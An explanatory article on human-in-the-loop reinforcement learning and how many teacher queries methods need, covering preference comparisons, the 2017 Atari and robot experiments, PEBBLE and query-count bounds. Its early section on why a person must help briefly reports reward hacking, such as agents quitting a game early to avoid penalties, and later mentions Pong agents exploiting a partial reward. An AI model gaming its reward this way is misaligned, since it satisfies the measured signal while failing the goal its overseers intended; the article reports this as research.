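# Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning and the Query Efficiency of Learning from Feedback

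## How an agent learns from a human teacher, and how the effort is counted

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person helps train an artificial agent by supplying information that the environment does not give. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought in more reward. With a person in the loop, the agent also learns from someone who judges its behaviour, shows it how to do the task, or steps in to stop a mistake.

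All of this takes human time. A training run can involve millions of actions, too many for anyone to judge one by one. Much of the research therefore concerns how few queries, or requests to a person, an agent needs before it behaves safely or nearly as well as possible. Researchers also study whether lessons from one task or environment reduce the number of queries needed in the next. This carry-over is called transfer.

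### States, actions and rewards

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the setting with a grid of cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right. One cell is the goal and gives a reward of +1, a few cells are lava pits and give −200, and every other cell gives 0. The cell where the agent stands is its state, and the four moves are its actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, either outright or by giving each action a probability. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, and the reward collected along the way adds up to the return:

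R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the grid is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in this field. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. If γ is 1 and every episode ends either at the goal or in the lava, a policy that ends in the lava once for every 200 times it reaches the goal has an average return of zero.

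### Why a person has to help

The rewards in the lava grid are specified in advance, but nobody knows quite how to specify them for a robot that tidies a house, and a formula that looks right may reward the wrong thing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of such "reward hacking", including agents that leave a game early to avoid negative rewards. A person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it, and the agent then has to infer the reward from that person's reactions.

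Even when the reward is clear, learning by trial and error can be dangerous. An agent that knows nothing about lava learns of the −200 penalty by falling in. This is harmless in a simulator, but a car learning this way on a public road could hurt someone. Abel and colleagues point out that self-driving cars learn with humans ready to intervene. Here, a catastrophe is an outcome that the teacher considers unacceptable even once, including during training.

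In the simplest arrangement, the person scores every action the agent takes. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this usually impractical because the person must work continuously, the agent has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Most of the methods they survey instead train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly the teacher would rate a behaviour. The model learns from a limited number of the teacher's answers, and the agent can then practise against its predictions while the person does something else.

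### Four kinds of feedback

In a comparison, the teacher sees two stretches of behaviour, often short video clips, and picks the better one. Comparisons are easy to give, even for someone who could not do the task, but each one carries little information because the agent learns only which stretch the teacher preferred. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a reward model trained on comparisons can learn to reward an incidental feature of the preferred clip instead of what made it better.

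A reward label is a teacher's rating of a single behaviour or action, either a score or just "good" or "bad". It gives the agent direct evidence about one point of the reward function. But the teacher has nothing to compare the behaviour with, so their standard for "good" may shift slightly from one day to another.

In a demonstration, the teacher does the task, for instance by walking a safe route to the goal. The agent gets a whole sequence of sensible actions at once, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly rates a preference between two trajectories as generally less informative per query than an expert's trajectory. But many reward functions fit the same route, since the teacher may have gone around a cell because of lava or because the way around was just as short. Demonstrations also require a teacher who is good at the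 task. A mentor is a teacher who demonstrates one step at a time, showing on request the action they would take in the current state.

In an intervention, a person blocks the agent's action or takes control for a while as the agent is acting. In the protocol of Abel and colleagues, when an agent next to the lava tries to step into it, the human blocks the move, and the agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower. The agent therefore learns that stepping into lava is penalized without ever doing so. Unlike a block, a takeover also shows the agent what to do instead. Corrections are similar to interventions but come after the agent has acted. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to a stretch of behaviour that makes the result preferable to the original, so every correction also implies a comparison between the two.

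In many experiments, the person is replaced by a simulated teacher, a program that answers from a known reward function or a trained model. This affects how far one can trust the resulting counts. Abel and colleagues, for example, used a program to do the blocking in their experiments.

### From preferences to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, the agent needs some assumption about how a teacher's answers depend on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If behaviours A and B have total rewards r_A and r_B, the teacher prefers A with probability

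P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose path A reaches the goal and has a return of 1, while path B wanders harmlessly and has a return of 0. Then exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the teacher picks A with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 101 and 100 would also give 73%. With a difference of 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick either path, and with a difference of 3, the teacher picks the better path 95% of the time.

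Learning reverses this calculation by estimating the difference in reward from the teacher's choices. If a teacher prefers A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. In practice the reward model is usually a neural network that predicts a reward for each step and adds these up over the clip. Training adjusts the network to make the teacher's recorded answers as probable as possible. The agent then uses the model to improve its policy, and its new behaviour supplies clips for the next round of comparisons.

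The formula makes comparisons less useful when the two items are very close or very far apart in value. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), which multiplies the difference in value by a factor for how reliable the teacher is, recommends not comparing items of nearly equal value, since the answers are then close to random. When the values are far apart, the answer is predictable but doesn't show the size of the difference. A path into the lava at −200 loses to harmless wandering practically every time, but so would a path at −20. Comparing these paths therefore shows that lava is bad but not whether it is a catastrophe or a nuisance, which is the distinction the comparison is meant to establish.

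### Two different counts

Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment that a method needs, whether or not the teacher observes them. Query complexity is the number of questions it must ask the teacher to reach a stated level of performance or safety. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) defines the same two quantities for ordinary classification, where a learner draws n(ε, δ) unlabelled examples and asks for labels on q(ε, δ) of them, and its error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

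If the teacher scored every step, the number of queries would equal the number of environment steps, but it can be far smaller. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, cite earlier experiments in which agents learned complex tasks from roughly 100 to 1,000 queries over about a million environment steps.

A method can often save queries by taking more steps in the environment, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much effort a step takes. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly assumes that interactions with the environment take little effort. That is reasonable for a simulated robot, but not for an assistive device such as an exoskeleton, the kind of machine Park and Collins (2026) consider in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. The user of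 such a device has to try out each new control setting before comparing it with the last one, so every query also requires a physical trial.

### Asking well-chosen questions

Active selection means choosing queries by how much the agent is likely to learn from the answers. Its advantage is easiest to see when the agent has to find a threshold. Suppose a robot has 1,000 speed settings, and only the teacher can tell which are safe. All settings up to a certain one are safe, and all settings above it are too fast. The robot can ask the teacher whether any particular setting is safe.

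A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. Nine answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 possibilities and ten can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so any strategy needs at least ten questions to guarantee telling 1,000 possibilities apart. *Auditing* (2013) gives the general bound as the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses and notes that binary search attains it for thresholds, up to a constant factor. In a binary search, the robot first asks about setting 501. If the teacher calls it safe, the limit lies between 501 and 1,000; if not, it lies between 1 and 500, so 500 candidates remain either way. The next nine questions leave at most 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

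The robot needs far more questions if they are random. To be certain of the limit, it needs a "yes" at the highest safe setting and a "no" at the one just above it. Each random question has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of testing a given setting, so testing both takes about 1,500 questions on average. After ten random questions, about 167 settings could still be the limit. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) explains that, in general, learning a threshold to within an error ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels if they arrive at random and on the order of log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them.

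Thresholds are close to the best case, though. Real teachers answer inconsistently near the threshold, and a single wrong answer sends binary search into the wrong half. Repeating each question helps. For one noisy version of the problem with N positions, *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that on the order of log N · log log N labels suffice, while a learner that cannot choose which positions to ask about needs at least on the order of N. But Zhu warns that exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple problems with favourable noise, and that under heavy noise a classical lower bound rules out any improvement over labelling randomly chosen examples.

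An answer teaches the agent nothing if the agent can already predict it or if the teacher is choosing at random. If two candidate reward models both put the chance of A winning at 50%, the answer is as unpredictable as it can be, but it doesn't help the agent decide between the models. If one model puts it at 95% and the other at 5%, the answer is just as unpredictable beforehand, but it now provides about 0.7 bits of information about which model is right. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore object to methods that pick the comparison with the least predictable answer, since those methods drift towards the pairs that people find hardest to judge.

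### Measuring the effort

The most common measure is the number of queries needed to reach a target. In Park and Collins's simulations of users, a reward model needed 958 random queries to bring its error rate in predicting preferences on new pairs down to 10%. A standard form of active selection needed 563, and their own method needed 413. At two minutes per query, their method would save 18.2 hours over random selection. These figures depend heavily on the target, and their method needed only about 50 queries when the test pairs had a clearer difference between the options. Standard active selection did worse than random selection when the users' preferences depended on the largest number of outcomes tested. Researchers also use this measure for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than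 20,000.

Another measure is performance after a fixed number of queries, which suits a project that can pay for only a certain number of answers. For example, Park and Collins's method had an error of about 7% after 1,000 queries in their default setting. The two measures can rank methods differently, because a method that learns quickly at first may level off early.

Some questions are harder to answer than others, which a count of queries does not show. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore lists time per query and cognitive load as measures of effort as well as the number of queries. It notes that binary ratings are quick to give but that more of them are needed to train a policy. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) give figures for a simple task, learning to sort words into positive and negative.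 They timed people recruited online and ran the learning with simulated annotators. The last column is their query counts multiplied by their modelled answer times.

| Question | Queries to 75% accuracy | Seconds per answer | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | about 95 |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | about 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | about 55 |

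Ranking needs far fewer queries but slightly more total time. The richer questions can each yield more than one bit because they have more than two possible answers. The pick has 8, which gives up to 3 bits, and the ranking has 120, which gives up to 6.9 bits, but people take longer to answer these questions.

When a person can take over from a robot, a natural measure of their effort is the share of steps they control. If they steer for 50 of 1,000 steps, the share is 5%, whether they took over once for a long stretch or ten times briefly. Some studies count interventions instead. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 9.3% fewer interventions than earlier methods needed. Neither measure includes the time spent watching, and someone who intervenes twice in an hour may have had to pay attention for the whole hour.

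### When the agent stops needing the teacher

An agent that keeps working after its training calls for a measure that runs over time. Regret is the total shortfall of its performance against a reference policy, such as the best available one or the mentor's own:

Regret(T) = sum over steps 1 to T of (reward under the reference policy − reward the agent receives)

Regret is of little use here without a query count, because an agent that asks its mentor at every step and copies the answer has no regret relative to the mentor but saves the mentor no work. An agent that never asks may repeat the same mistake forever. The goal is for both regret and the query count to be sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than T. As Zhu points out, sublinear regret implies that the agent's average performance converges to that of the reference policy.

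The same arithmetic applies to queries. Let Q(T) be the number of queries in the first T steps. If Q(T) is sublinear, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help, Q(T)/T, shrinks towards zero, so the agent becomes increasingly self-sufficient. Suppose one agent asks √T times in T steps and another asks on 1% of its steps. After 10,000 steps, both have asked 100 questions. After a million, the first has asked 1,000 and the second 10,000, and the second will need someone on call for as long as it runs. The first agent's questions never stop entirely, but they become so rare that one person could look after more and more such agents.

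Sublinear regret does not guarantee safety where catastrophes are possible. If the agent can restart after each fall into the lava, it may keep falling in indefinitely, at an ever lower rate, and its average regret will still converge to zero. A safety guarantee has to limit the total number of falls.

The lava grid shows how both demands can be met. Abel and colleagues' program keeps a table of the moves the human has blocked and blocks them automatically from then on. Twelve moves lead into lava, so the human blocks at most twelve times, however long the agent runs, and the agent never falls in. Someone has to keep watching until the agent has tried all twelve, after which the human can, in their word, "retire". Most real environments have far too many states for a table, so a classifier has to recognise dangerous moves that no person has blocked, and a single miss can be a catastrophe.

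## Comparing pairs of video clips: the 2017 Atari and simulated-robot experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that people could train deep neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots just by comparing short video clips. The agents never saw a reward from the environment. Researchers had taught agents through comparisons before, but mostly on small problems where someone had listed the features that might matter. A deep network doesn't need such a list, but it may need thousands of hours of experience, and it was unclear whether a person could guide one with a few hours of feedback. Researchers have since trained language models the same way, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

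### Three processes at once

The method uses one neural network for the policy and others for the reward model, and it trains them through three processes. In the first, the agent acts in the environment while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. The second selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third trains the reward model on the person's answers. The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps training while the person compares clips.

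Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person picks the clip they prefer, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.

The person answered more questions early in training than late. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random, so the reward model could learn from these before the agent began training on its predictions. After that, the rate of questions fell in proportion to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after two million frames. Questions continued throughout training because an improving agent gets into situations that no earlier clip showed.

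### From choices to rewards

The predicted rewards, added up over each clip, go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training fits the reward model to the person's answers by minimising the following loss:

loss = − sum over all comparisons of [μ_A · ln P(A preferred to B) + μ_B · ln P(B preferred to A)]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If they chose B, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are ½. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person picks A, the comparison adds −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. If they pick B, it adds −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The person judges only whole clips, but over many comparisons the model learns to predict a high reward for the kinds of steps that appear mainly in preferred clips.

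People also press the wrong key now and then, even when the choice is obvious. In the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction to

P′ = 0.9 · P + 0.05

If the rewards of two clips differ by 10, the plain formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. One wrong answer then adds 10 to the loss, as much as 32 of the correct answers in the example above. With the correction, the probability of either answer never falls below 5%, so no single answer can add more than 3.

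A few hundred comparisons are not much data for a neural network, so the reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on a different random resample of the answers, and the agent received the average of their normalised predictions as its reward.

The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This skips pairs for which all three networks predict near-even odds. But the predictions can also vary because of something that doesn't affect what the agent does, and Christiano and colleagues called their method "a crude approximation" to measuring how useful an answer would be.

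### What 700 comparisons taught

The researchers tested the method on eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. First they removed every clue about the goal except the comparisons. Episodes no longer ended when the robot fell over, since the agent would have learned from the ending that falling is bad. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black bar. They still knew the true rewards and used them to grade the agents.

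The experiments compared three kinds of training. In the first, contractors answered the queries after reading a short description of the task. In the second, a simulated teacher always picked the clip with the higher true reward. In the third, the agent learned directly from the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

On the robot tasks, contractors answered 700 queries and the simulated teacher answered 350, 700 or 1,400. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers took between 35 minutes and an hour. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although their progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour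 that usually leads to reward a little later.

Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. But on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, people did clearly better than the simulated teacher. They were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the official reward.

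Each Atari game took about 5,500 human labels, or roughly five hours of work. Each label compared two 25-step clips, for a total of about 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million the agent took. Watching all 50 million at normal speed would have taken more than 900 hours.

In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. In Seaquest and Q*bert, agents trained on simulated labels reached that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved considerably but never matched it. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. With human labels, the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels beat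 ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

These results have some weak points. Each human result comes from a single run, while those with simulated feedback are averages over three or five, and one of the researchers stood in for the contractors on two robot tasks. The contractors also had quite specific instructions, such as to prefer the clip in which the one-legged Hopper's centre moved further to the right and to break ties by height. These are close to a written reward function, so the experiments mainly measure how many comparisons it takes to convey a goal that someone has already specified.

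In three further tests, the researchers taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function, which is closer to the method's real purpose. They gave the feedback themselves. With 900 queries, in less than an hour, they taught the Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. A robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, also in under an hour. After about 1,300 queries, an Enduro agent kept level with other cars for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted this. The evidence for these results is a set of videos, because there was no true reward to score the agents against.

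By then, human time was no longer far more expensive than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run required about $25 of computing and about $36 of labeling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That holds for an Atari game, which anyone can judge after five minutes of play, but less so for tasks that only an expert can judge.

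### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out what made the method work, the researchers removed or changed one part at a time and retrained the agents with simulated labels. Collecting all the answers at the start was one of the most damaging changes. A reward model trained only on early, clumsy behaviour captures only part of the goal, and an agent that maximises that part can behave strangely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves.

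Agents also did worse on the robot tasks when single frames replaced clips, and they would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. A longer clip was more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. People needed a moment to understand any scene, and beyond that their answer time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose roughly the shortest length at which that initial moment no longer made up most of the answer time.

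Another test trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. This score contains far more information than a choice between two clips, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale that the network had trouble fitting them. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

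The most surprising result was that, on some tasks, agents did better when the program picked pairs at random than when it picked those on which the ensemble disagreed. In other problems, such as finding a threshold, active selection can exponentially reduce the number of queries needed. In a 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues reported that selecting pairs by disagreement did no better than random choice and slowed down the training of the reward model, so they dropped it.

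### Getting more from each answer

A person who answers every three to five seconds, with each answer carrying at most one bit, provides at most about 1,200 bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues put the real figure at a few hundred. Several later methods work within this limit and are designed to make each answer more useful.

Ibarz and colleagues had an expert play each game and trained the agent to imitate the expert before the comparisons started. They could also generate extra comparisons without human labels by assuming that a clip of the expert was better than a clip of the inexperienced agent. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 without. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never finds anything worth rewarding, the agent made no progress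 from comparisons alone. But in Enduro the expert played rather badly, and the agent would have done better without the demonstrations.

The agent can also produce varied clips itself. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel had the agent explore without a task before anyone answered a question, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. In the 2017 experiments, the first clips showed a robot twitching at random, and it is hard to say which of two twitches is better. After free exploration, PEBBLE's robot has tried many movements, so the first answers are more informative.

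PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience by storing and reusing it. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with algorithms that discard experience after learning from it. The stored rewards would otherwise go out of date as the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step after each change. If the person's latest answers indicate that leaning forward is bad, every stored step in which the robot leaned forward gets a lower reward, and the agent can learn from those steps without repeating them.

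PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher to match an agent trained on the true reward. A person taught it to do a backflip with 50 queries, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment. This 18-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different learning algorithms and the evidence is again a video. PEBBLE's free exploration requires no knowledge of the task, whereas other researchers have saved queries by pre-training the reward model on earlier tasks.

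### Questions the agent can use

*PEBBLE* found no benefit from active selection on simple tasks either. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their first test, the agent was a point that had to cross a square to a goal in the opposite corner, with eight queries in total. When the program picked clips at random or by disagreement, most of them came from parts of the square that the agent no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent choose its next move.

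Saved experience makes this more likely because it contains everything the agent has done since training began. Choosing clips by how much the networks disagree can make the problem even worse, because the networks differ most where they have the least data, which is often in situations the agent rarely encounters.

As a simple remedy, Hu and colleagues choose clips at random from the agent's latest trajectories, usually the last ten, and use a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They also take half of the experience for each policy update from those same trajectories, so that the agent trains on behaviour the teacher has recently been judging. To give the reward model more training data, they cut each pair of clips into 20 pairs of shorter snippets and label each one with the teacher's answer for the original pair.

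A short proof shows why accuracy near the current policy is what counts. Let ε be the average error of the reward model over the states and actions that the policy actually visits, and let α be the average error that the agent makes in estimating long-run returns from those predicted rewards. Then

average error in the estimated value of the policy ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 100·ε + α. Errors in places the policy never visits do not affect the bound, but the bound covers only the value of the current policy, so a much better policy could still exist.

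The table shows average scores over five runs with a simulated teacher. PEBBLE selects questions by disagreement in these runs, and the last column gives the scores of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Hu and colleagues | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
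| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

On the walking task, the new method did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. On the quadruped task, it did about as well with 600 comparisons as PEBBLE did with 1,000. The humanoid learned almost nothing from 5,000 comparisons with either method, so a hard task may require a minimum number of answers, however well the comparisons are selected. Scores also varied a lot between runs. On the walking task with 100 comparisons, the standard deviation was 163 for PEBBLE and 133 for the new method.

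The choice of questions accounts for a good part of the gain. On three tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only how PEBBLE chooses questions and still saw a large improvement. Performance fell when they instead drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history. In a small test where people gave 100 answers about a running robot, Hu and colleagues' method again learned faster than PEBBLE.

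This way of counting has a drawback for safety. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a robot is trying to pick up blocks, but the program asks about something else and the teacher answers that the robot must not hurt people. They regard the query as wasted because the answer doesn't help the robot pick up blocks. But an agent that could cause a catastrophe may need that answer. If a program asks only about recent behaviour, nobody comments on a dangerous action until the agent has taken it or come close.

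### Better estimates of what the agent does not know

Another possible reason disagreement failed is that three networks estimate the reward model's uncertainty poorly. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, replace the ensemble with a probability distribution over reward models. Their network has two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. Describing how uncertain each of those weights is, and how it depends on every other, would take more than 16 million numbers.

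Their method, PreferenceEKF, avoids this by allowing the weights to vary in only 200 directions. It first trains the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way, and finds the main directions in which they changed. Within these directions, it describes the uncertainty with a bell-shaped distribution, which takes only 200 × 200 = 40,000 numbers. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, then updates the distribution after every answer:

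new estimate = old estimate + K · (answer − predicted answer)

The factor K increases with the model's uncertainty. The filter needs only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all earlier answers. This made the filter about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks.

To choose a question, the program samples 100 reward models from the distribution and looks for the pair with the highest expected information gain:

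information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward model were known

When all the sampled models consider a pair a toss-up, the two terms cancel out.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks, with 60 queries per task and a simulated teacher that got roughly 5 to 15% of the answers wrong. They measured how well the reward model predicted the teacher's answers to new pairs. PreferenceEKF did significantly better than the ensemble. It did almost as well with random questions as with selected ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Its advantage therefore came mostly from learning more from each answer, but choosing questions by information gain improved the ensemble's results a good deal.

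The better predictions did not lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train policies on recorded data, all the methods produced policies that performed similarly, at or slightly below the level of one trained on the true reward. A distribution with a single peak suits one teacher with one set of preferences, and no method predicted the answers well when they came from many different people.

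### Asking about what the person taught poorly

All of these methods treat the teacher as equally reliable on every aspect of a task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people can attend to only a few things at once. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but give little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot that infers a reward from these demonstrations can become confident that the distance to people hardly matters, and must then use its first few questions to correct the mistake.

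In their method the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop or how upright the cup is. The robot first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that are irrelevant. It uses an earlier technique to find statistical signs of neglect in the demonstrations, and a language model to pick out irrelevant objects. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, but discards its estimates for the neglected ones and treats all their possible weights as equally likely. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have weights close to zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so a program that maximises information gain will pick pairs of movements that differ in those.

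The baseline used the same active selection without the sorting step. In simulation, the new method's reward was 13.0% higher after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four queries in a scene where the robot carried a utensil past a stove and the teacher had neglected the distance to a person and the direction the utensil pointed. Sorting errors reduce the benefit. If the robot wrongly classifies a feature as neglected by the teacher, it discards a good estimate and has to learn it again.

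The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who answered ten queries for each of two tasks. The sorting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. But the robot had the correct list of neglected features from the start, so the study didn't test the sorting itself.

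Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation but showed no clear preference for having one. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. The simulations showed a similar problem when there was only one neglected feature. The explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after a few more queries. Answers about a single feature show whether the person wants more or less of it, but not how much of anything else they would give up in exchange.

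## Exploring first and asking later: a proved bound on the number of reward questions

Kong and Yang take nearly the opposite approach to Hu and colleagues, who saved queries by asking only about the agent's recent behaviour. Their agent explores the whole environment before the teacher answers any questions, and a program then picks a small set of state-action pairs for the teacher to label. Kong and Yang proved an upper limit on the number of labels needed. The limit depends on how complex the reward function is, but not on how complex the environment is or how close to optimal the policy has to be. A theorem can show what the number of answers depends on, while experiments like those on Atari show that a few thousand were enough for a particular game.

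### From exploration to a policy

In the first phase, known as reward-free exploration, the agent receives no reward from the task, but the program gives it a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. If the environment is small enough to list every state in a table, the bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The agent plans ahead to collect these bonuses, so it will pass through familiar states to reach ones it hardly knows. The program records everything the agent does.

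The second phase begins with the choice of questions. The program has a class of candidate models, each of which gives every state-action pair a probability that the teacher will call it "good". It scores each recorded pair by how much the models can still disagree about it:

score of a pair = largest difference between the predictions of any two models that nearly agree on all the pairs chosen so far

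The program picks the pair with the highest score, recalculates the scores and picks again. This calculation doesn't use the teacher's answers, so the whole list is ready before the first question, and several people could divide it up and work through it at the same time. With binary search, each question depends on the answer to the previous one.

The program then fits a model to the teacher's labels and gives each pair a reward of 1 if the predicted chance of "good" is above one half, and 0 otherwise. Finally, the agent computes a policy from the recorded transitions and the learned rewards, without acting in the environment again.

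### The bound and an example

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of labels is at most

H · dim_R² / Δ²

The horizon H appears because the reward may differ at each step of an episode, so the program learns a separate reward function for each step. The margin Δ measures how clear the teacher's answers are. If the teacher gives the right label at least 80% of the time for every pair, Δ is 0.3, the difference between 0.8 and the 0.5 of a coin toss. Kong and Yang treat Δ as a constant and shorten the bound to H · dim_R².

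The quantity dim_R measures the complexity of the reward function, which is roughly the number of unknowns the agent has to determine before it can predict the teacher's remaining answers. Formally, it is the larger of the eluder dimension and the Kolmogorov dimension. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of state-action pairs in which each answer could still surprise someone who roughly knew all the earlier ones. The Kolmogorov dimension describes how quickly the number of distinguishable models grows as they are compared more precisely. If the teacher's answers depend on a weighted sum of d known features, both dimensions are at most about d.

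Suppose a delivery robot makes ten moves per episode, and whether a move is good depends on five features, such as its speed and its distance from people. Then H · dim_R² is 10 · 25 = 250, and dividing by 0.3² gives about 2,800 labels. Ten features would require four times as many. With five features and a teacher who is right only 60% of the time, the number would be 25,000. Moving the robot to a building with ten times as many rooms would not change the number of labels, provided the same five features still determine which moves are good.

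That proviso matters because, if every state-action pair can have its own unrelated reward, dim_R is the number of pairs and the bound grows with the square of that number. Asking about every pair several times would then take fewer questions than the bound allows.

### Why the environment and the accuracy drop out

The agent learns how the environment works by acting in it, which requires no answers from the teacher. A more complex environment therefore means more exploration and a longer record. To see why a longer record doesn't mean more questions, consider the scores of the pairs the program picks. Kong and Yang show that the scores of the first N picks add up to at most about dim_R · √N, so their average is at most dim_R/√N. Scores never rise, and the program always picks the highest. After N picks, no pair anywhere in the record can therefore score above dim_R/√N. This falls to Δ when

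N = dim_R² / Δ²

The length of the record does not appear in this calculation.

The bound does not depend on the target accuracy because of the rounding. Suppose the teacher calls a move good 81% of the time and the model predicts 72%. The prediction is off by nine percentage points, but both numbers round to "good", so the learned reward is exactly right. Once every prediction is within Δ of the truth, every recorded pair has the correct reward, and more answers would not improve it.

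To get closer to the best policy, the agent has to explore more. Let ε be the largest acceptable shortfall in expected return. For an environment with S states and A actions, the agent needs on the order of

H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε

episodes, so halving ε multiplies the exploration by between two and four and leaves the number of labels unchanged.

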